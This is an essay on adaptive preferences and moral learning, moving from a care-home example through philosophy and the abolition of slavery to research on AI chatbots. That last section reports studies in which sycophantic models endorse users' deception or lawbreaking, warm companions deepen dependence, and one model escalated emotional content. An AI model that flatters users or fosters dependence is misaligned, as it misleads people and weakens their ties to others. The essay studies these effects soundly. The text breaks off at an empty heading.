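The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the character, and that everyone understands the description the same way. Either assumption may fail for someone with dementia, or for someone too proud to compare herself with a woman who cries.

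### When a change creates its own supporters

Some changes alter what people care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. Nobody can try it before deciding, and the friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret because they now have a vampire's tastes.

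Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it also changes their core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Parents may be deeply glad they had children partly because having them changed what they wanted. If they had remained childless, they might have been just as glad of that.

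In the care home example, suppose that before the companion came, the daughter would have scored a life with weekly visits at 8 and a life with few visits at 4. Two years later, she scores weekly visits at 5 and few visits at 7. Both times, she prefers the life she has. Averaging her scores would give 6.5 for weekly visits and 5.5 for few, but that gives her earlier and later judgments equal weight without any reason to think she judged equally well both times.

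Sometimes a person clearly knows more after a change than before it. Someone who learns to read can appreciate novels that meant nothing to them before, and Mill understood poetry better after his depression than he had as a boy. Their approval of the change is some evidence that it was good, because they gained an ability and still remember life without it. So it would help to know whether the daughter can describe what was good about her old Sundays. If she remembers only the long drive and the trouble parking, she may have lost the ability to judge them.

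Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can decide whether they want to discover who they will become. That may be a fair way to decide whether to have a child, though the child gets no say. It is a poor way for a daughter to decide about her mother's visits, because much of the burden would fall on her mother.

### Checking satisfaction against other evidence

No measure avoids all these problems, but different measures fail in different ways. Asking the mother, the daughter and the nurse how satisfied they are gives three answers, but all three people may have adapted to the same arrangement. Finding out whether the arrangement is good requires evidence that is less distorted by adaptation, or distorted in the opposite direction.

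Health and behaviour are useful evidence because others can observe them without relying on what a person says. The mother's weight and sleep can get worse while she says she is fine. But behaviour adapts as well. The fox stops jumping for the grapes, and a resident who rings the bell for months without an answer stops ringing. Staff can't tell a contented resident from a discouraged one by counting rings. They learn more by removing obstacles, for example by offering the mother a visit that requires no effort from her and causes her no embarrassment, and seeing whether she accepts.

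People who have lived under both arrangements are another source of evidence. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who have experienced two pleasures are the proper judges of which is better. Paul's problem affects these judges too, because their most recent arrangement may have shaped their tastes. People who move back and forth are therefore especially helpful. A respite resident who spends two weeks in the home every few months, or an agency nurse who also works somewhere without a companion, can compare the two while both are fresh in their minds.

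Newcomers notice things that everyone else has stopped seeing. A woman in her first week at a care home may ask why the lounge is empty on Sunday. She may also be miserable because she has just left her own house, which would be true in even the best home. Her questions about particular features are better evidence about the home than her general mood, and staff should write them down before anyone explains to her how things work.

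Residents who leave can matter even more, because a survey of current residents excludes them. If 24 of a home's 40 residents are satisfied and 10 of the dissatisfied ones move out, the satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has become happier. A manager could telephone the family of each resident who leaves. Some will have left because of the fees or to be nearer a hospital, so the manager would need to sort the answers by reason. Residents who die also drop out of the survey, and the record should include their last months.

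Judgements that people made before the change show what they valued before the arrangement could influence them. But people often expect a new situation to make them more miserable than it does, because they overlook their capacity to adapt. Their later judgements may understate the harm, because they no longer notice some of what they lost. If residents expected to hate the arrangement and do hate it two years later, it has failed by both judgements. If they dreaded it and now like it, staff need other evidence to find out whether they adjusted happily or gave up.

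Together these measures can separate some of the things that the mother might mean by giving her week 8 out of 10:

| Evidence | If she is content | If she has given up hope of visits | If she is lonely but uses the scale differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating of her own week | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Her rating of an invented resident who cries alone every Sunday | Low | Low | High |
| What she wanted before the companion came | Quiet weekends | Weekly visits | Weekly visits |
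| Sleep and appetite | Steady | Steady or slowly getting worse | Poor |
| Response to an offer of regular visits | Turns some down | Hesitates, then looks forward to them | Accepts at once |

A real person will seldom match one column exactly. The mother could have a poor appetite because of a new medicine, or accept every visit out of politeness. She might also have both given up hope and changed how she uses the scale. If the evidence remains mixed, the daughter should still offer visits, because her mother may have only stopped asking and could be lonely for the rest of her life without them. That would be much worse than wasting some Sunday afternoons on visits she doesn't want. The daughter should make the offer several times, since someone who has given up hope may not believe it at first. If her mother still says no after a few months, and is sleeping and eating well, the daughter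 has good reason to believe her.

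## How has the testimony of affected people corrected moral error?

The daughter has little to lose by believing her mother, but people who profit from an arrangement may lose a great deal by believing those it harms, as slaveholders would have. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), Elizabeth Anderson, who also read Mill's youth as an experiment in living, asks how anyone can know, without assuming that the present view is right, that the world learned something when it turned against slavery and did not just change its mind.

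In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Elizabeth Anderson proposes judging a change in moral views by the process that produced it. Doctors put more trust in a drug trial if neither they nor the patients knew who was getting the drug, whatever the result. Moral views likewise deserve more trust if they come from a process that reduces bias or tests norms in practice. Anderson makes this comparison in the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, and adds that a better process does not guarantee a true conclusion.

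### Power and argument

Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes and then criticises Anderson's argument that people with unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. According to Anderson, they seldom reject a moral principle outright, and more often adjust their account of the facts until the principle no longer applies.

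The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet opposed slavery and believed that all human beings had the same rights. But he imagined that slaves, if freed at once, would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that their masters, whom he knew to be guilty of rape and murder, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. He therefore wanted emancipation to take decades. Anderson points out that he thought women, by contrast, should have equal rights immediately.

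In "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices" (2015), Anderson argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to change the minds of Americans who defended slavery. The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, did not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about how to apply it. A slaveholder could accept the rule and reply that, if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. Asking him to imagine being a slave also failed, because he pictured himself as someone he already believed unfit for freedom. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. A slaveholder could make his principles and judgements fit together while still owning slaves, and many white abolitionists shared his racist assumptions and his deference to the Bible,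 which contains rules for keeping slaves.

### What contention adds

Anderson thinks that contention supplied what argument lacked. By contention she means all the ways people challenge the rules they live under, including lawsuits, petitions, strikes and revolts. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and there was no stream of northern workers going south to become slaves, although slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than wage workers in the North.

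An escape is better evidence of how a slave felt than an interview would have been. A slave who told a visitor that he was unhappy risked a whipping, so many miserable people would have called themselves content. Someone who ran away accepted an even greater risk to leave. But those who stayed may have been content or afraid, so the number of runaways is a poor measure of how many people wanted to go.

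Other acts conveyed more specific information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. The authorities could no longer overlook the masters' abuses and granted some rights in response, such as free Saturday afternoons and a way to make formal complaints. Slaves who freed themselves and served as soldiers also made it harder to claim that black people were incapable of freedom.

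Anderson thinks contention has to disrupt ordinary life, because powerful people can otherwise keep talking without changing anything. During the civil rights movement, boycotts and televised violence embarrassed northern companies, which then pressed their southern branches to desegregate. Disruption can therefore change what people do, but a shop owner who desegregates to protect his sales may have learned nothing about justice. White southerners who wanted to keep segregation organised boycotts too. A boycott's success mostly shows how much economic power its supporters have. Its value as moral evidence depends on what it reveals about its supporters' lives, and on whether people who had avoided seeing this now see it.

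### Jamaica after slavery

At Christmas 1831, Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, led tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica in a strike. Some set fire to cane fields and sugar works. The militia suppressed the revolt, and the authorities executed several hundred people. Less than two years later, the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

*A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes the terms of apprenticeship. From August 1834, former slaves became "apprentices" for four to six years, depending on their occupation. Jamaica's planters received £6 million for the loss of their property, and the former slaves received nothing. The government transferred the power to punish workers from masters to paid magistrates. Apprenticeship was supposed to turn slaves into wage labourers, on the assumption that they would not work for wages without training.

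The apprentices pointed out that they had been doing the same work for years. They wanted full freedom immediately, so they could spend time with their families and choose their own hours and employers. Many who resisted ended up in workhouses, where overseers put them on the treadmill, a wheel of steps that prisoners had to keep climbing.

In 1837, British abolitionists published *A Narrative of Events since the First of August, 1834* by James Williams, an apprentice of about 18. Williams said that apprentices received more punishment than they had as slaves. An official inquiry then questioned other apprentices and largely confirmed his account. Field workers were supposed to serve until 1840, but apprenticeship ended for everyone in August 1838.

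Condorcet's fear of revenge proved wrong in Jamaica, where freed people marked emancipation with chapel services and celebrations. But sugar production fell, because many of them left the plantations or refused to work the old hours. White observers, including abolitionists, concluded that they were lazy and not ready for freedom. Anderson argues instead that people whom slavery had exhausted and kept poor needed rest and time with their families, and that it made sense for them to grow food for themselves rather than sugar for export. White abolitionists admired men who worked for themselves but did not see black farmers that way.

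These interpretations lead to different predictions. Lazy people would have neglected their own land as well, while people who wanted to escape their old masters would have worked willingly wherever they could keep the crop. The farms that freed people set up for themselves fit the second prediction better.

Planters and freed people also disagreed about what the experiment was testing. A planter who judged emancipation by sugar production could call a year a failure when a freed family considered it the best of their lives. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares such experiments in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people contested the terms of their work and gained more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. They also partly corrected racist views of black people. The Jamaican case suggests that the mother in the care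 home should help decide which results the Sunday trial measures, in addition to seeing them as the trial required.

### Did slaves' testimony end the British slave trade?

Anderson also draws evidence from the campaign that led Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807, an earlier change in which slaves had a less direct part. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells her story of John Newton, who was deeply religious but captained slave ships and tortured and killed slaves without moral scruples. He came to look back on this with horror after abolitionists began to challenge the trade.

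Tam objects that this campaign does not fit Anderson's theory. The people who founded it, signed its petitions and gave up sugar were mostly white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part but were a small minority. Cugoano called himself African, not British, and he wanted to end slavery itself, while most of the campaign wanted to end only the slave trade. Newton may also have changed his mind before the campaign started.

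Tam argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. In Parliament, supporters of the slave trade avoided the moral question and talked about its economic benefits. In Tam's view, the obstacle was a social norm. Britons regarded the trade as part of their nation's prosperity, and people feel bound to do what their group expects. The abolitionists succeeded by making the trade a source of national shame.

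The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, also finds a wide gap between knowing that something is wrong and acting on it. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which suggests that both sides had a guilty conscience. Very little changed in the short term. Brown compares this with people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway.

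But Brown also says that the abolitionists never really asked slaves what they wanted. Nearly all of them expected freed people to keep working, just without slavery. This supports part of Anderson's argument. Britons could recognise that slavery was wrong without consulting slaves, but they then designed apprenticeship, and the apprentices could have told them it was a mistake. Testimony probably did less than Anderson suggests to show that slavery was wrong, and more to show what should replace it.

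### Discontent before anyone complains

The apprentices knew what they objected to, but in *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) explains how an arrangement's victims can resist it even if they believe it is fair.

Railton distinguishes what people want from what is in their interest, which is what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid information. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse. If he happens to drink a clear liquid instead and recovers, he will probably want that next time. Experience will then have moved his wants towards his interests, even if he never finds out why the drink helped.

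Railton thinks societies can learn in a similar way. On his account, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that people would approve of it if they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally. If an arrangement heavily discounts one group's interests, it creates a potential for unrest. Railton compares this with a roof that collapses under snow. Saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker helps explain the collapse, just as saying that a society ought to have given a group's interests more weight can help explain why the group's members stopped cooperating.

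Members of a neglected group may lose morale or stop respecting authority even when everyone in their society believes it is just, and only later conclude that they were living under an injustice. Discontent can therefore be a sign of a problem when people's values have drifted in the same direction, because people can feel it without rejecting those values.

Railton lists several reasons why the warning may never come. The group may have learned to want only what it can get (adaptive preferences), or its members may be too weak, scattered or frightened to organise. Care home residents are often weak and spend much of the day in separate rooms, so their lack of protest is little evidence that they are treated well. Protest becomes more likely when a group gains resources, when repression eases, or when its members stop believing that change is impossible.

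Unrest can also mislead, because people protest when they lose unfair advantages, so observers still have to find out whose interests an arrangement neglects. Some of Railton's critics add that frustrated interests are enough to explain unrest, so calling the arrangement wrong adds nothing to the explanation. If they are right, the staff of a care home can learn from discontent that they are neglecting someone, but they need some other basis for judging that neglect is wrong.

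### Hearing complaints without a revolt

Learning from unrest is slow, and in Jamaica hundreds of people died in the process. In *Moral Progress*, Kitcher (2021) looks for a method that would make progress "less chancy and less bloody". According to Rottschaefer (2012), Kitcher had earlier based his case for moral progress mainly on the abolition of slavery and the recognition of women's rights and gay rights.

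Kitcher calls his theory democratic contractualism. He holds that people gain moral insight together, through conversations that include everyone an arrangement affects. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains that participants must exchange reasons and also be open to one another's needs and feelings. Kitcher models these conversations on those of early humans, who he thinks sat down together in small groups to discuss whatever was troubling them.

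Kitcher thinks the evidence that something is wrong is usually a complaint. Since some people accept harmful roles without complaining, Kitcher also wants societies to review the ideals and identities they consider suitable for each group. Even if no resident of the care home has objected, staff could ask why everyone expects a good resident to be undemanding.

Slavery in Jamaica shows the main weakness of this method. Planters had no reason to talk openly with their slaves, and slaves could not speak freely to people who could have them flogged. Even in a fair conversation, people may agree to change a habit and then not change it.

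*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) considers whether better methods could themselves be a form of moral progress, as well as a way of achieving it. On that view, a care home that began listening to residents would have improved even if it then made a bad decision. But that improvement would not show that its decision was right.

### Disbelief and missing words

Speaking up achieves little if nobody believes the speaker, or if the speaker cannot say what is wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes both problems in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

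She calls the first testimonial injustice, which happens when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. The concept is missing partly because people like them have had little influence on the society's shared ideas. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she did not know how to describe her reason for leaving and said it was personal, and the office turned her down. Women who met to discuss her case discovered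 that many of them had been through something similar, and they coined the term "sexual harassment".

Tom Robinson could explain exactly what had happened, so a new term would not have saved him. Wood, by contrast, needed other people to compare experiences with. The care home may have both problems. Staff may dismiss what a resident says because she has dementia, although she could be confused about the date and still be clear about being lonely. Another resident may say only that she feels "a bit low" until she hears how other people spend their Sundays.

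Listeners can also believe an account of harm and use it against the people who suffered it. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes how many antislavery authors of the period argued that slavery damaged slaves' minds and morals. They often wanted to refute the claim that black people were naturally inferior. But opponents of immediate abolition could use the same argument to justify delay, by saying that such damaged people were not ready for freedom.

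### Do personal accounts change minds?

So much else changed during the campaigns against slavery that we cannot tell from history how much difference personal accounts made. Experiments can measure the effect of such accounts, though on a much smaller scale.

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin et al., 2021) reports 15 studies of how people treat political opponents. Some were surveys in which participants read about an opponent who supported a view with either facts or a personal experience. Others looked at real exchanges, including face-to-face conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and 137 interviews from Fox News and CNN. People respected opponents more when those opponents described personal experiences rather than facts, particularly if the experiences were relevant to the issue and involved harm. They also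 doubted such accounts less than they doubted facts.

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether personal stories could change people's attitudes as well as increase their respect for opponents. In three field experiments, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about either unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters and listened without judging them, voters became less hostile, and the change lasted at least four months.

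The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This is a good result for a single conversation, but it would not turn many slaveholders into abolitionists, and the voters had much less to lose than slaveholders did. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman found more consistent effects from telling people about an outsider's experiences than from asking them to recall similar experiences of their own.

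These experiments show that stories can persuade people whom arguments do not, but they don't show that the listeners' new views are more accurate. If people rarely doubt personal experience, a false or unusual story may persuade them as easily as a true one. The inquiry in Jamaica dealt with this by asking other apprentices whether Williams's account was right.

### Was abolition an accident?

If abolition depended on luck, its success may seem weak evidence that people had learned anything. Brown argues that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, even in industrial economies. In his view, the British elite would have had less reason to argue about slavery without the American Revolution. He also doubts that other countries would have followed without Britain's power in the nineteenth century. 80,000 Hours, summarising his argument,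 adds that slaves rebelled in many civilisations. If lasting moral campaigns against slavery were bound to happen, there should have been several, but only one arose.

People can discover something true by luck, as Alexander Fleming did when mould contaminated one of his dishes and he noticed the effect of penicillin. But if British diplomats and warships spread abolition, the later worldwide agreement is weaker evidence that abolition was right than it seems, because the governments that gave in to Britain did not reach that conclusion independently.

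Slaves' own resistance is more independent, because people who had never heard of the British campaign ran away and rebelled in many places and periods. Haiti also counts against Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Slaves there rose up in 1791 and by 1793 had forced the French authorities to declare them free, when Britain was still trading in slaves.

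However, enslaved people's resistance is weaker evidence against slavery than abolitionists would have liked. Someone who escapes slavery rejects being a slave but may not object to slavery itself, and some people who escaped later owned slaves. To conclude that slavery is wrong for anyone, people have to recognize that almost nobody accepts it for themselves and that no relevant difference justifies forcing it on others. Slaveholders resisted the second point, so testimony could not entirely replace argument.

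In *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, Smyth (2020) defends the use of such untidy history. Scientific theories also have messy social origins, but some ways of organising research lead to the truth more reliably than others. Smyth thinks the same may hold for the processes through which people came to care about those at the bottom of society, though he describes his own history as tentative and selective.

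A bigger problem is that Anderson draws general lessons mainly from one kind of case. The abolition movements she compares in several countries influenced one another, and almost everyone already agrees that slavery was wrong. A fair test of her method would include movements that went wrong. In the nineteenth century, American women described how drunken husbands beat them and spent the family's money. They were right about the harm, and their campaign helped to bring about Prohibition in 1920. But the remedy failed, and the country repealed it in 1933 after years of illegal drinking and organised crime. Testimony is probably a better guide to what hurts people than to what will help them, which is why freed people's continuing part in the experiments with free labour was so important.

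### Whose testimony should count?

Many slaveholders lost money and status through emancipation, and some were sincerely distressed. If suffering is evidence against an arrangement, their suffering seems to count against emancipation.

Anderson holds that moral principles are ones everybody could accept together, and that mass resistance by slaves showed that principles permitting slavery did not meet this standard. But slaveholders did not accept abolition, so a lack of agreement cannot settle the matter on its own. Bias helps to distinguish the two cases. Slaveholders had been able to enforce their demands for generations, and the British government even compensated those in its colonies for their losses. This power is a reason to trust their moral judgement less, although their losses were real.

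Railton suggests comparing losses by asking whether, other things being equal, it would matter more to someone to be in one person's position and have that person's interest met, or to be in the other's. Few people who understood both positions would think that a planter's income mattered more than a field worker's freedom from forced labour and the whip. In the care home, the son's free Sundays matter, but someone who imagined living both his life and his mother's might still think that two hours in a car mattered less than a week without company. The comparison depends on knowing what both lives are like, and it assumes that everyone's interests count equally, which slaveholders denied.

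The people who speak for a group may also differ from those who suffer most. Equiano and Cugoano were free, literate men living in Britain, while most field workers in Jamaica were women who could not publish. White abolitionists often emphasised cruelty and asked for pity, and Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights. But a published author may care more about political rights than a field worker, who may care more about land or a shorter working day.

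The actions of large numbers of people can show whether their spokespeople have missed something. After emancipation, thousands of freed people moved to land of their own, regardless of what others had said on their behalf. Institutions can also seek out people who don't speak up. A residents' committee tends to attract those who can walk to the meeting and enjoy arguing. Staff could also choose residents by lot and visit them in their rooms, with an interpreter or a relative if necessary.

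### Those who cannot testify

Some of the people who suffered most from the slave trade died before they could describe it. Abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed 454 people packed into its hold. Thomas Clarkson, a leader of the British campaign, said the diagram horrified everyone who saw it. It showed how little space each person had, but it could not show what any of them would have said.

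Infants and animals can't argue or organise a boycott, but they react to what happens to them. A baby cries when hungry, and a hen that can choose between two cages shows which one she prefers. These reactions are evidence of experience, but they have to be interpreted by adults, who often have an interest in the answer. Many countries have laws against cruelty to children and animals, so moral progress doesn't always require mass resistance by the victims. Other people can sometimes argue on their behalf. People with advanced dementia may depend on this too. A nurse who has known a resident for years may recognise a grimace that a new colleague would miss.

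Future people cannot react yet, so their advocates can only predict what they will undergo, and nobody living can correct a mistaken guess about what they will value. People who now live with the effects of decisions made 50 years ago can at least say what the decision-makers overlooked. For example, a care home about to sign a 20-year contract could ask residents who have lived under an earlier one what they wish somebody had asked before signing it.

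## Can AI change what people feel, or keep them from noticing harm?

Even a care home resident who can speak for herself has to notice that something is wrong and identify the cause before she can complain about it. Suppose her daughter doesn't visit one Sunday. The resident spends the afternoon alone (the event) and feels miserable (the feeling). She decides that she is miserable because nobody came, rather than because she slept badly (the explanation). She tells the night nurse (the report), and the staff stop assuming that residents prefer to be left alone and start arranging visits (the response). If any step fails, the staff don't learn from her experience.

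AI can affect all five steps, and small effects can compound because each step depends on the one before. If the mother spends a Sunday alone and each of the other four steps works 80% of the time, the home learns from about 41% of such Sundays. If a companion reduced each of those chances to 70%, the home would learn from about 24%.

### The event

People often act on what an assistant suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the problem group said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, although nobody had instructed their chatbot to give advice. In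 the problem group, the rate was 77.7% if the model had personal information about the participant and 73.6% if it did not. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, and they followed over 60% of the advice with the most serious consequences.

These figures are based on what participants said they did. The advice was also safer than it might be elsewhere, because a second AI system screened every message and replaced any that it classed as harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

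When advice changes what happens, the result can still be good evidence about the advice, as it was when the resident gave up his walking frame and broke his hip. An event that AI prevents is harder to learn from. For example, someone who has talked through a quarrel with an assistant may never mention it to a friend who might have told them to apologize.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 592 Americans discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic assistant, which agreed with them, or a neutral one, which set out several views without taking sides. Those who used the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had talked about the problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or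 relative understand.

The same researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one. But by the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. They may have kept seeing their friends but asked them for less advice.

### The feeling

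In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to people's feelings when a chatbot behaves like a friend. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with joking, claiming emotions and showing an interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

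At first, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and the sadness grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also more eager to seek AI companionship in the future.

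Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together but can separate, as they do in addiction. In the trial, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Some would have shown this pattern by chance, since ratings vary from week to week, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more did.

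The warm versions raised people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 after each conversation, and that benefit also shrank. After four weeks, they had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, and the estimate ruled out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social contact did not clearly change either. Participants who talked about emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

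So if the mother asks staff to bring her companion back, her request is evidence that she wants it but only weak evidence that it does her good. Her sadness when it breaks down is just as ambiguous. People felt the strongest pull toward a moderately warm version, while the warmest put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models had become friendlier over that period, and the typical 2025 model was not much less friendly than the version with the strongest pull.

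*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly earlier trial in which researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started. This doesn't show that longer use caused the differences, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may talk more.

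On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. But the researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and people given personal prompts, such as one about what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, though also less dependent on the chatbot.

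A chatbot built for therapy has done better. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College studied 210 people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Depression fell by roughly 0.85 standard deviations more among those who used Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. Because the comparison group was a waiting list, the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something supportive to talk to. The participants also had more room to improve than a sample of the general public, because they already had symptoms.

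### Relief that hides a problem

Relief is real whenever someone feels it, but it hides a problem if it removes a feeling that would have led them to deal with the cause, and the cause remains. A painkiller can bring the same relief after an operation as during appendicitis, but only the patient with appendicitis might put off seeing a doctor because of it.

If the mother is grieving for her husband, a companion that comforts her at night hides nothing, because nobody can bring him back. If she is lonely because her daughter has stopped coming, the same comfort may keep her from asking for a visit. Her mood after each conversation would look the same in both cases. Staff would learn more by offering her a weekend without the companion, with a nurse to sit with her if she needs it. If the loneliness comes straight back, the companion had been covering it, whereas if the companion had helped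 her to telephone an old friend, she would still have that friend to talk to over the weekend.

Discomfort can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a useful conversation seem harmful. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed a problem felt worse for a while than those who had discussed hobbies, but thinking about the problem may have been more useful.

AI can also make a feeling stronger. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day pilot before their main trial of relationship advice. They saw the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions. An AI companion that escalated emotion in this way could turn a mother's mild disappointment about a missed visit into anger.

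In the main trial, 992 people sought advice from an assistant every day for five days. For some, it remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire. Repeated use had more effect than this personal information on how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed. But everyone in the trial used an assistant, so some of the change over time may have come from answering the same questions five days running.

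Finally, AI can change how people feel about one another. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They felt much more understood by their assistant but not significantly less understood by other people, so they felt almost as understood by the assistant as by people. This narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The trial compared two assistants, so it doesn't show that people with the sycophantic one were less satisfied than they would have been with none.

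If this explanation is right, people found their friends less satisfying in comparison with an assistant that always agreed, even though their friends were as good company as before. The same could happen with the mother's Sundays. After six days with a companion that never tires or changes the subject, an ordinary visit from her daughter may feel flat. She might then sincerely tell staff that she doesn't enjoy visits much.

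In the long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas in the other long trial, those with a sycophantic assistant felt more understood. Perhaps people tire of charm sooner than of agreement, but the trials differed in too many other ways to tell.

### The explanation

A bad feeling helps a person correct themselves only if they connect it with the right cause. After a quarrel, someone may feel uneasy because they behaved badly or because the other person did, and they may well ask an assistant which was the cause.

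Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The Decoder reports one of the milder cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the missing bins unfortunate.

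In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Their unease might have led them to apologise, but the model's replies gave them a reason to ignore that feeling.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar check with 1,099 people and got a milder result. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Both findings can be true, because a person can understand someone else's view and still not want to apologise. The result may also have been milder because the neutral assistant did not challenge anyone. If most of the harm comes from never hearing an objection, replacing praise with neutrality would change little.

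An assistant usually hears only one side of a quarrel. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. The assistant rarely invented facts and far more often confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that a partner was a narcissist. The partner was not there to disagree. If the daughter asks the companion why her mother was short with her on the phone, it may tell her that her mother is still settling in. Her mother won't know that she asked, so she can't correct the answer if it's wrong.

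Lopez-Lopez and colleagues think people's sense of when to trust their own judgement suits a slower world, where others openly disagree with them and mistakes come to light over time. In a private conversation with an agreeable assistant, people lose those signals but keep the sense of confidence that normally depends on them.

Some effects would be hard for people to explain even with an honest assistant. In the three-week trial, a randomly chosen person with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 56% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The researchers could detect this difference by comparing hundreds of people, but a participant who found her friends a little disappointing that month could not know how she would have felt with a different assistant. She could have attributed her disappointment to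 the weather or to her friends.

The results of advice are also hard to trace. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of the people who discussed a problem with a model did something it suggested, yet two or three weeks later they were no better or worse off on average than the people who had talked about hobbies. Some may have gained while others lost, and some decisions, such as a change of career, take longer than three weeks to judge. In the meantime, most people who followed the advice had little evidence of whether it was good.

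### The report

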